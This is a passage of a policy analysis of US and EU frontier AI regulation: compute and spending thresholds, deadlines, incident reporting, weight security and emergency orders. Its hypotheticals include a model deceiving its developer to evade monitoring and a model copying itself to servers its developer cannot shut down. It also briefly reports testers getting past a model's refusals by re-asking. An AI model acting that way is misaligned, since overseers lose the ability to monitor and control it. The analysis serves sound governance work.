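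One argument for waiting is that companies need to know the standards before they can meet them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. If the rules are on time, companies have about six months before their first frameworks are due. The framework deadline does not move, so if the rules are three months late, companies have only about three months to respond. Counting the deadline from the publication of the rules would prevent this, but would create another duty with no fixed date.

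The argument for delay is weaker for frameworks, because California has required them since January 2026 without waiting for detailed federal rules. Large developers in California have therefore already written theirs, and Morrison Foerster advises companies preparing for Illinois's requirements to begin by reviewing that material. The federal rules could require changes, but revising a framework takes less time than writing one.

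A shortage of auditors is a better reason to delay audits. Illinois requires an auditor with experience employing or hiring frontier safety experts, and few organizations can have done much of this work yet. Morrison Foerster tells developers to identify possible auditors before January 1, 2028. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the first compulsory one, which would also give the auditor practice.

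Delaying a requirement doesn't by itself produce more auditors, though. A firm deciding whether to hire safety specialists wants to know when clients will have to pay for them. Illinois sets a fixed date, but under the FRONTIER Act's verification duty, would-be verifiers would have to build up their staff before anyone was obliged to use their services. The bill's ordinary audit requirement, by contrast, takes effect on a fixed date, regardless of how many auditors are available. This is partly reasonable, since an auditor needs no federal license and existing firms could do the work. But a company that has just become large must find an auditor within 90 days, however scarce they are, while the very largest companies can wait for a market in verifiers to develop.

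The need to hire is the reason that applies most directly to a growing company. One person works about 520 hours in 90 days. AEI's rough estimate for New York's law is 1,070 to 2,810 hours of work in the first year. Completing that work within 90 days would take between two and about five and a half full-time employees, instead of roughly one over a year. Some of it could wait until after the company published its framework, but a short deadline can still raise the number of specialists a company needs at once.

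A company that has spent $1 billion on AI in three years can afford those employees. Finding them in time is harder, but the company should usually see the deadline coming. For example, if it has spent $760 million over the past 36 months and that total is rising by $40 million a month, it will pass $1 billion in six months. With the entry period, it has about nine months to hire people and write a framework. A company that begins training its first frontier model should have even better notice, because it chooses the date.

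A longer wait also delays the benefits of compliance. Suppose a framework averts $2 million in expected harm a year, the amount that would justify the $2 million compliance cost assumed earlier. A 90-day wait gives up about $500,000 of that benefit, and a one-year wait gives up all $2 million. The loss could be greater if the company released a much more capable model during the wait. Ninety days therefore seems a reasonable entry period for a framework under the FRONTIER Act, and there is little reason to give a full year to a company that already has a framework under California law. A longer wait is easier to defend for the first audits, as long as it ends on a date that auditors and developers know in advance.

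## Do compute, revenue and spending show which developers could cause a catastrophe?

Training compute and spending predict fairly well which developer will first build a model with a new dangerous ability. They are much worse at predicting which developers will have that ability a year later, because catching up takes far less compute than developing it first. Revenue is the weakest measure, since it mostly reflects how many paying customers a developer has.

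Compute is the usual test partly because it correlates with a model's ability. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, calls this correlation strong for a given type of model. Large training runs are also hard to hide because, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out, they need scarce chips and energy, which regulators can track. But a legal threshold has to work for years, while the relationship between compute and ability keeps changing.

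### The same ability for less compute

Researchers keep finding better model designs, training methods and data, so a given ability takes less compute each year. If the compute needed falls by a constant factor g each year, an ability that takes C operations today will take

C / g^t

operations after t years. At a threefold yearly gain, an ability that needs 10^26 operations today needs 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, after three years. At a sixfold gain, it needs 10^26 / 216, or about 4.6 × 10^23.

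| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after one year | After three years | Time until it needs less than 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 5.3-fold | 1.9 × 10^25 | 6.7 × 10^23 | 1.4 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |

The true rate is very uncertain. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), from the research organization Epoch AI, reports that existing estimates range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, so sixfold is slightly above the range. Over three years, the gap between the lowest and highest estimates compounds to a roughly 25-fold difference. The compute needed for a specific dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, could also fall faster or slower than the compute needed for general performance.

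At early-2025 prices, the cost of training a model with that ability would fall from about $100 million to $3.7 million after three years at the threefold rate, or to $460,000 at the sixfold rate. In Epoch AI's median projection, the compute that hardware delivers per dollar also grows 1.3-fold each year, which would cut those costs to about $1.7 million and $210,000. Heron, the invented start-up with $20 million in revenue, could pay for either run from its sales, although it would also need staff and money for failed experiments.

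Comparing two real models gives a rough check on the threefold example. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train and scores 126. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, took less than a sixth as many and scores 133. The difference implies an efficiency gain of about 2.8-fold a year, close to the example. This is weak evidence, though, because it rests on one pair of models and the uncertainty ranges of their scores overlap.

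### Distillation and reasoning

Distillation can save a follower even more compute. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, then uses that model's answers to train a smaller one from scratch with 5 × 10^24. The FRONTIER Act has no clause on distillation, so the smaller model appears to fall outside the bill, and the laboratory would not have to publish a transparency report on it. A second company that paid for access to the large model and trained its own model on the answers might never become a frontier developer.

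Compute thresholds also don't count the computing power used to run a model. Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to teach models to work through a problem before answering, and these models often do better when they reason for longer. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a much smaller version of o1 that could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Within months, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both fields.

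Users have some control over how long a model works on a problem. Someone who downloads a model can run it for longer, or run hundreds of copies together, without adding to the developer's total training compute.

Even the training total can be hard to calculate. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, or to repeat part of a run that failed. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for the final run, 1 × 10^25 on failed attempts and 3 × 10^25 to generate data. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 if everything counts and 7 × 10^25 if only the final run does. The FRONTIER Act's text does not settle which figure applies, so the law could either cover this developer or exempt it.

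California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that smaller, specialized models could prove just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. The bill would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute to train. Their developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

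The mini models partly support this argument. They show that a small model can have advanced abilities, but not that one could cause a catastrophe. The argument is also an odd reason for a veto, because it is a reason to cover more models, and the veto left even the largest ones uncovered. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

### How far open-weight models trail

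In 2026, the best open-weight models were only months behind the best closed models, whose weights are private. Falling compute requirements would matter little if other developers took ten years to catch up with the leaders.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which no closed model was significantly better. The average gap was six months if the open-weight model had to have the higher score outright. Both figures probably understate the real gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, which their developers can train for more directly, and closed laboratories don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the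 forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by a factor of almost two, which would make Epoch AI's four months closer to eight.

Cyberattacks are among the risks that frontier laws address, so tests of hacking ability are more relevant than general scores. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

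AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open-weight models seem to have narrowed it. However, the simulated networks had no human defenders, and AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it used few of them. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so they probably look slightly weaker than they are. The comparison does not show that open-weight developers can reproduce the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

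American evidence is broadly similar. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly weaker than the best closed American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the next version, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on Epoch's own cyber index. Epoch and AISI measure different things, so this result does not mean that the gap has widened again since AISI's tests.

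A model several months behind can still do harm. Later in October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. These attacks fall far short of a catastrophe as the FRONTIER Act defines it, but they show that a freely available model can do skilled offensive work cheaply. Safeguards offered little protection in AISI's tests, where testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again a few times.

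A rule that stopped the release of models like GLM-5.2 would also deprive defenders of them. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### Which tests DeepSeek and Moonshot would meet

DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, show how poor a guide to ability compute can be. Epoch AI gives these estimates, though those for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

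| Model and developer | Release | Estimated training compute | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

These scores differ too little to rank the models with confidence. But Kimi K2.5 scored about as well as Grok 4 had six months earlier, with roughly one eighty-sixth of the estimated compute. If the estimate for GPT-5 is right, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025 was not a frontier model under the American state laws either. OpenAI would still be a frontier developer if it had trained another model above the threshold.

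Developing these models would not give DeepSeek or Moonshot any duties under the American state laws or the FRONTIER Act, even if either company earned $10 billion a year.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|
| State laws and the FRONTIER Act | Below the compute threshold, whatever the company's revenue or spending |
| Anthropic's framework | Below the compute threshold |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Below the presumption, but the Commission could designate the models |
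| Ball's 2025 bill | Covered only if the developer has spent $1 billion on AI research and development over 36 months |

At early-2025 prices, the training compute for these two models would have cost about $4 million and $6 million. Either company would therefore have reached Ball's $1 billion threshold mainly through other spending, such as experiments, staff and chips.

Their newer models may have used much more compute, and Z.ai's may have too. Z.ai's GLM-4.7 took an estimated 4.4 × 10^24 operations in December 2025. GLM-5.2 would have needed about 23 times as much to cross the American threshold six months later, which is possible but would be a very large jump.

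All three companies are Chinese, and a lower American threshold would not by itself make them comply. The evidence shows more about what a developer can now do with a few million dollars' worth of compute than about what American exemptions have let through so far. An American start-up could use the same methods.

### What revenue and spending add

Revenue reflects how widely people use a model, which matters for misuse, but it is a poor measure of use for open-weight developers. Anyone can run their models without paying them, and they often charge little for their own service. In AISI's simulated attack, a full-length run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. A million such runs would earn Anthropic about $85 million and DeepSeek about $1.2 million, or nothing if users ran downloaded copies of V4-Pro on their own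 machines.

Spending is a better guide to which developers lead. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies develop frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The newest abilities appear first at companies like these. On Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and by between four and 14 months overall. The most capable models in AISI's cyber tests have consistently been closed.

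This is the best evidence for concentrating the heavy duties on large developers. If a new danger first appears at a company that must test for and report it, officials learn about it before smaller developers can reproduce it. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. But a few months is a short time for a hospital with old software, and the next developer to reproduce the danger may have no duties under the size tests.

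### More models above the threshold each year

As leading developers use more compute, more models also exceed a fixed threshold. Epoch AI's 2025 report projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030. It estimated the compute used in the largest future training run from trends in investment, hardware and training time. It then assumed that other models' compute, relative to the largest, would be distributed much as it has been since 2010, and counted the models above the threshold.

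| | Conservative scenario | Median | Aggressive scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^26 by 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Models above 10^26 by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The wide range comes mostly from uncertainty about investment, how many models developers release and how many of those are close to the largest. Epoch AI counts only models that are publicly known and in some way important, and it counts a model and its later fine-tuned versions as one. A law that required a report on every new version would generate many more reports than these figures suggest.

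The projection is also a count of models, while the duties fall on developers. One laboratory might train 20 of the 235 models, and many of the other developers would have only light duties because they are small. The projection is therefore stronger evidence of a heavy workload for the regulator than of a heavy burden on start-ups.

As training runs grow, a compute threshold has to rise to single out the leading developers, but as training becomes more efficient, it has to fall to cover everyone who can build a model of a given ability. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the compute behind the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. If today's largest run took 10^26 operations, the largest in three years would take about 10^28. If efficiency also improved threefold a year, developers could by then reproduce today's best model with 3.7 × 10^24 operations. A threshold that stayed at 10^26 would then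 be about 100 times too low to single out the leaders and 27 times too high to cover every developer whose models have the abilities that first worried lawmakers.

The threshold should therefore rise if the aim is to learn about new dangers from the companies that meet them first, but fall if the aim is to cover every model above a certain level of danger, unless defenses improve enough to make that level of ability harmless.

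### Raising thresholds but not lowering them

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary's goal would be thresholds that cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the others. But the Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds, not lower them to cover a risky developer that falls below them. An increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication and apply only to later obligations.

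This limit lets a start-up raise money for a run of 5 × 10^25 operations knowing that no official will bring it under the law halfway through. It also keeps Congress, rather than an appointee, in control of how many companies the government regulates. If the number of covered models grows as Epoch AI expects, the threshold may need to be raised more often than lowered, because an office that receives hundreds of reports has less time for the most dangerous models.

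The main argument against the limit is that Congress acts slowly. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, it falls ninefold between one of the bill's reviews and the next, two years later. At the second review, the Under Secretary could find that models trained with 2 × 10^25 operations had become dangerous but have no power to cover them. A mistaken increase might also be permanent. The Under Secretary could argue that repealing it only restores the number Congress chose, but the bill does not say so.

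Small start-ups would also avoid the heavier duties under a lower compute threshold, because the bill's revenue and spending tests would still apply. If the threshold fell to 10^25, a start-up with $20 million in yearly revenue that had spent $60 million on AI over 36 months would have only the light duties. The heavier duties would fall on companies like B in the earlier comparison, which already meets both tests.

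The limit makes more sense for the revenue and spending thresholds than for the compute threshold, because inflation and rising training costs raise the appropriate dollar figures while better algorithms lower the appropriate compute figure. Congress could let the Under Secretary lower only the compute threshold, with a minimum of perhaps 10^25 and the same 180 days' notice. This would preserve most of the certainty for start-ups.

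Congress would need to write such a power clearly. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses the major questions doctrine, under which American courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic or political importance. An explicit power with a stated minimum would be easier to defend in court than one an agency inferred from general wording.

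California's SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment of its threshold, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The reassessment can show that the threshold is out of date, but changing it takes a separate decision.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan's company-based approach would avoid most of these problems. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect the list of companies spending that much to change more slowly than the technology, so legislators would have to update the threshold less often.

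A company-based law can also address dangers that don't depend on any one model's training compute, such as a developer failing to protect a valuable training method from spies, or an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems. And if the company has to report on its work regularly, nobody has to decide whether a small update counts as a new model.

One objection is that developers would split their spending among several companies to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that an attempt at evasion would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act's affiliate rule takes a similar approach to related companies.

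If many developers behind the frontier could build cheap models that help people make biological weapons, a spending test would miss them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good solution to this problem, though they suggest investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient. They still think the largest companies would need rules of their own. That seems right, but it supports using a spending test alongside other measures.

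### Testing the model, or letting an official decide

A capability test measures the danger more directly. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI develop a changing definition of a frontier model, based on the capabilities that matter for the risks the law addresses. The law would cover a developer whose model is efficient but dangerous, but not one whose model is large but harmless.

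But a capability test can't settle a model's status until the model exists, and some dangers arise during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought them under the law. Outside testers would reduce this problem, but their results would depend on which test they used. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short tasks and almost seven behind on the long attack, so a legal limit based on the short tasks could cover a model that a limit based on the long attack would leave out.

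Rules can let an authority designate models below a compute threshold, as the EU's do. An official could then consider test results, the number of users and whether the developer plans to publish the weights. However, a small developer could not tell from its own accounts whether it would be covered. Officials may also examine the wrong models. For example, the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly did not cover open-source models when The Next Web described them.

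Timing is the harder problem for designation, especially with open-weight models. AISI planned to test Moonshot's Kimi K3 once its weights were public, and by then anyone could have a copy. Officials would have to decide before release, so the developer must first tell them the model exists. A compute threshold can trigger that notice even if it measures danger poorly, as long as it is low enough to include efficient developers.

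## Which safety duties should apply during an exemption or deferral?

No size test reliably identifies the developers with dangerous models, so some of them will be exempt or not yet required to comply. A public-safety exception limits the risk by keeping a duty in force during an exemption, deferral or waiver because breaching it could endanger the public. For example, a law could excuse Heron, the invented start-up with 40 employees and $20 million in yearly revenue, from writing a framework but still require it to report stolen model weights.

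The argument for these exceptions has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Frontier rules exist to prevent catastrophes.
2. A warning of danger is as valuable from a small developer as from a large one.
3. Some duties cost little until danger appears.
4. Those duties should therefore bind every frontier developer from the first day.

### How well the premises hold up

Most people agree that frontier rules exist to prevent catastrophes. State Senator Edly-Allen, who sponsored Illinois's SB 315, said it was about "putting responsible safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe occurs", in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*. The California Legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, according to the findings in its *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). In the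 same findings, it called timely incident reporting essential and warned that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future.

The second premise holds for theft, since stolen weights are just as dangerous when a small company loses them. Heron's warning may be more useful than a large developer's, because officials already receive regular risk summaries from large developers and may never have heard of Heron. But if Heron's model is no better than one anybody can download, its theft adds little danger. The premise is also weaker for misuse by customers, because such misuse grows with the number of customers.

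The third premise is true of incident reports, urgent warnings, truthful statements and whistleblower protection, but not of securing model weights, which costs money every day. An emergency order costs a company nothing until the government issues it, but it could then force the company to close.

The conclusion also holds only if the duty prevents enough harm to justify its cost. Incident reporting could easily meet that condition, because even a tiny reduction in risk would be worth the assumed cost of $50,000 a year.

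### Incident reports and urgent warnings

SB 53's reporting form covers the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. If preparing a report took 40 hours at $200 an hour, it would cost Heron $8,000. One incident could require reports in three states, but all three laws let officials accept compliance with a suitable federal reporting rule instead. For this modest cost, the authorities can warn likely targets in time to protect them. A hospital that hears about a stolen hacking model within three days can disconnect its most vulnerable systems, but a warning delayed by a year would probably be useless.

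California, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act require incident reports from frontier developers regardless of revenue. New York appears to do the same, because the governor's signing memo refers to reports from "a frontier developer" without mentioning size (reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). A small company could easily overlook this duty. For example, Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes the Illinois law as applying to large developers, although the statute's reporting duty has no revenue test.

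| Law | Deadline for an incident report | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | The developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
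| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | The developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |

Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, call New York's 72-hour reporting limit a marked departure from California's 15 days. When the clock starts can matter as much as the length of the limit. Suppose an engineer at Heron finds unexplained gaps in a frontier model's logs on day 0. By day 2, the company has good reason to believe that the model deceived its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. It confirms this on day 9.

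Heron's report is due on day 5 under the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, and on day 12 under New York's rule as the governor described it. In California it is due on day 17 if Heron "discovered" the incident when it had good evidence, or day 24 if it did so only when it was sure. A small company without its own investigators may take longer to be sure, so Illinois's wording suits small developers better.

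California, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act also require a warning within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Under the FRONTIER Act, the warning goes to a law enforcement agency, while the two states also allow developers to warn other suitable authorities. Giving a warning costs very little. Deferring the duty would make no sense, because the danger could pass or kill people before the duty began.

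However, the two state laws can require this warning too late. They require it only for a "critical safety incident", and stolen weights or loss of control count as one only after someone has died or been injured. If thieves took Heron's weights and threatened to attack a hospital the next day, neither law would clearly require Heron to warn anyone. Under the FRONTIER Act, the theft alone is an incident, so the 24-hour duty would apply before the attack. The states could fix this by removing the injury requirement.

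These duties are also weak without penalties. California and Illinois do not fine small developers that fail to report. In New York, the Attorney General and the new oversight office will be able to enforce the RAISE Act against large frontier developers, according to Davis Polk. Individuals cannot sue under the act, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher. A small developer that hides an incident may therefore face no penalty in any of the three states. The FRONTIER Act's penalty of up to $1 million a day applies to frontier developers of every size.

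### Securing weights

California, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act all treat the security of model weights as part of a developer's framework. Since small frontier developers don't need a framework, none of these laws directly requires them to protect their weights. Under the FRONTIER Act, Heron would have to report a theft within 72 hours but would have no specific duty to guard against one. The EU AI Act requires every provider, large or small, of a systemic-risk model to have adequate cybersecurity.

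Delaying security for model weights is especially harmful because nobody can recall a stolen copy. If a company's weights are stolen in 2028, securing them in 2029 won't undo the theft.

The difficulty is the cost. Suppose a full security program costs Heron $1 million a year, or 5% of its revenue. To pay for itself, the program would have to cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion harm by at least 0.1 percentage points. A reduction that large is plausible for a very capable model but not for one far behind the frontier.

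A cheaper duty would cover only basic controls. Heron could limit who can copy the weights, log every access and require two people to approve a transfer. If these controls cost $150,000 a year, they would need to cut the yearly chance of the harm by only 0.015 percentage points to justify the expense. They would make theft by an employee or an ordinary criminal harder, though they would not stop a determined foreign intelligence service. Basic controls should therefore apply from the first day, while a full program could wait until the company needs a framework. A developer that plans to publish its weights needs the controls only until release.

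### Truthful statements

A duty not to lie places almost no burden on a company. California and Illinois forbid every frontier developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them. Both laws excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a reasonable, honest mistake about a model's abilities is not a violation.

The FRONTIER Act's rule on false statements is much narrower for small developers. It covers only statements in transparency reports, and a small developer's report need not discuss catastrophic risk. If Heron falsely advertised that it had tested whether its model could help with biological weapons, the rule would not apply, though a general law against deceptive advertising might. Adopting the state wording would close this gap.

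Deferring this duty would allow false reassurance, which leaves the public worse informed than silence does. It can lead a hospital to buy a dangerous product, or an official to inspect another company first. The duty could make a cautious company say less, but the good-faith defense reduces that risk.

### Protecting whistleblowers

Employees are sometimes the only people outside management who know about a danger, especially at a small developer that has no auditor. Under SB 53, a frontier developer of any size may not prevent certain employees from telling the authorities or their managers about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so.

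A small company's main routine task is to notify these employees of their rights, either with a permanent notice at work or in writing once a year. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. A company with 40 employees would struggle to guarantee anonymity anyway, because managers could often guess who had complained.

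If Heron fires an employee for a protected report, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the firing, Heron must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway. If the employee wins, the court can also order Heron to pay their legal fees. The risk of a lawsuit gives even a small developer a reason to obey, although the state cannot fine it.

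The whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A start-up may have nobody with that job, so an ordinary engineer who notices a danger might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The protection would fit small companies better if it covered anyone who works on the model.

Illinois also has whistleblower protections, according to Morrison Foerster. New York dropped them from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The July text of the federal FRONTIER Act has none. That bill would let any member of the public, including an employee, report an incident confidentially, but it would not stop the company from firing the employee afterwards. Its limits on state law concern disclosures "by a developer",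 so California's protection for employees' disclosures would probably survive.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines such a risk as one that is "present or impending". The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement.

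The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must, while the provisional order is in force, issue a final order with a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding.

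The developer has ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. If Heron asks on day 5, the decision is due by day 35. If it comes that day, the provisional order ends on day 42 unless a final order has replaced it.

Heron's low revenue would not protect it from an order. Violating an order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, half of Heron's yearly revenue, and a willful violation can carry up to ten years in prison. But the Secretary could not use this power against a company that has never started training a model with more than 10^26 operations, however dangerous its models are.

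An order can cover some smaller models from a frontier developer. It applies to any later model trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs, unless the order states otherwise, so Heron could not avoid a suspension by distilling its model into one that took 10^24 operations to train. But an order can do little about weights that the developer has already published.

SB 53 contains no comparable power to issue emergency orders. If a federal power took effect only after a deferral, the government could not use it to stop a known danger in the meantime, so emergency orders are among the clearest candidates for a public-safety exception.

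### Could a government abuse emergency orders?

An official could use an emergency order to punish a company for its politics or to help a rival. A small developer would be more vulnerable than a large one because it has less money to get through a suspension. If Heron spends $60 million a year, a 45-day halt would use up $7.4 million. A final order issued near the end of that period could extend the halt to about 135 days and bring the total to $22 million, more than Heron's annual revenue.

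The bill's safeguards require the Secretary to show at a hearing that adequate evidence supports the order, send every order to Congress within three days, and lift it once the danger has passed. Section 8 would also be the only way for the federal government, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This should make it harder for officials to stop a model through informal pressure or an unrelated law.

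The protection is weakest during the first 45 days. The Secretary can have a hearing officer conduct the hearing but still makes the final decision on a challenge to the Secretary's own order. Until a final order follows, courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. If a mistaken provisional order expires without a final order, it may never be open to court challenge on other grounds, and the bill provides no compensation.

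Anthropic's draft bill would instead require the government to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. That would protect developers better but could take too long in an emergency. Congress could let an order blocking a model take effect immediately and give the developer a right to a court hearing within about two weeks.

The power still seems worth having. A 45-day halt that costs Heron $7.4 million is justified if it has more than about a 0.74% chance of preventing a $1 billion harm. A halt in response to an imminent danger should easily meet that threshold. The required chance would be higher if the halt were likely to bankrupt the company, which is another reason for a quick hearing.

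### Delaying publication on a condition

Section 4(d)(3) of the FRONTIER Act lets a developer delay publishing its transparency report when it supplies a model under confidentiality for reasons of security or national security. To qualify, the developer must send the report to the Under Secretary by the time it supplies the model. It must publish the report once it offers the model without those restrictions.

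Suppose Heron gives five power companies confidential access to its model on March 1 so that they can find weaknesses in their networks. It must send its report to the Under Secretary by that date. If it starts selling the model to the public on September 1, it must publish the report by then. The deferral therefore delays publication by up to six months but does not delay the report to the Under Secretary.

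The condition has little value when a report contains little information, as a small developer's report can. There is also no time limit, so the public might never see a report on a model that stays confidential.

The same design would work for other deferrals. A law could give a newly covered developer 90 days to publish a framework, provided it immediately sends the regulator a short notice with its name, its model's training compute and any dangerous abilities it has already found. The notice would take a few hours to write, and officials would at least know whom to call in an emergency.

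### Weights stolen from a small frontier developer

Suppose a former contractor copies the weights of Heron's frontier model, which took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. Heron discovers the theft the next morning, and nobody has been hurt.

In California and Illinois, Heron has no duty to report the theft, because it has not caused death or injury. If Heron later learns that someone has used the model to injure a person, it must report this within 15 days in California and 72 hours in Illinois.

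New York's original Act listed unauthorized access to weights among the possible safety incidents, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Pozza and colleagues report that the amended Act adopted some of California's key definitions. If these include the definition of an incident, Heron would have no duty to report in New York either.

Under the FRONTIER Act, Heron must report the theft to the Under Secretary within 72 hours, and to the police within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An emergency order would not help much, because it binds Heron, its affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly work with them, but not an independent thief.

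If Heron sells the model in the EU, it should already have had adequate cybersecurity, and the Commission could fine Heron if it did not. If the theft counted as a serious incident under the AI Act, Heron would also have to report it without undue delay.

The FRONTIER Act handles this case best because officials hear about the theft before anyone is hurt. But the basic controls described above would probably help more than a faster report, since they might prevent the theft.

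### Loss of control below the compute threshold

Company B, another invented developer, earns $200 million a year and has never used more than 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model. Suppose that during routine software work, its model copies itself onto outside servers that B cannot shut down.

B has no duty to report this under any of the three state laws, because it is not a frontier developer. California and Illinois encourage frontier developers to report incidents involving smaller models but do not require it. Even for a model above 10^26 operations, both states would require a report only after the loss of control had caused death or injury.

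The FRONTIER Act gives the government less power over B than over Heron, although B has ten times the revenue. B would not have to report the incident, and the Secretary could not issue an emergency order. The government would have to rely on B's cooperation or another law. The EU AI Act presumes that B's model poses systemic risk, so B would have to report the incident if it was serious.

| Law | Theft from Heron, nobody hurt | Loss of control at B |
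|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No required report | No required report |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Probably no required report | No required report |
| Illinois SB 315 | No required report | No required report |
| FRONTIER Act | Report within 72 hours | No required report and no emergency order |
| EU AI Act | Report if it counts as a serious incident | Report if it counts as a serious incident |

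If a frontier developer had trained the smaller model, the American rules would still not require it to report the incident. But SB 53's whistleblower section covers dangers from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, so an employee who warned the authorities could be protected.
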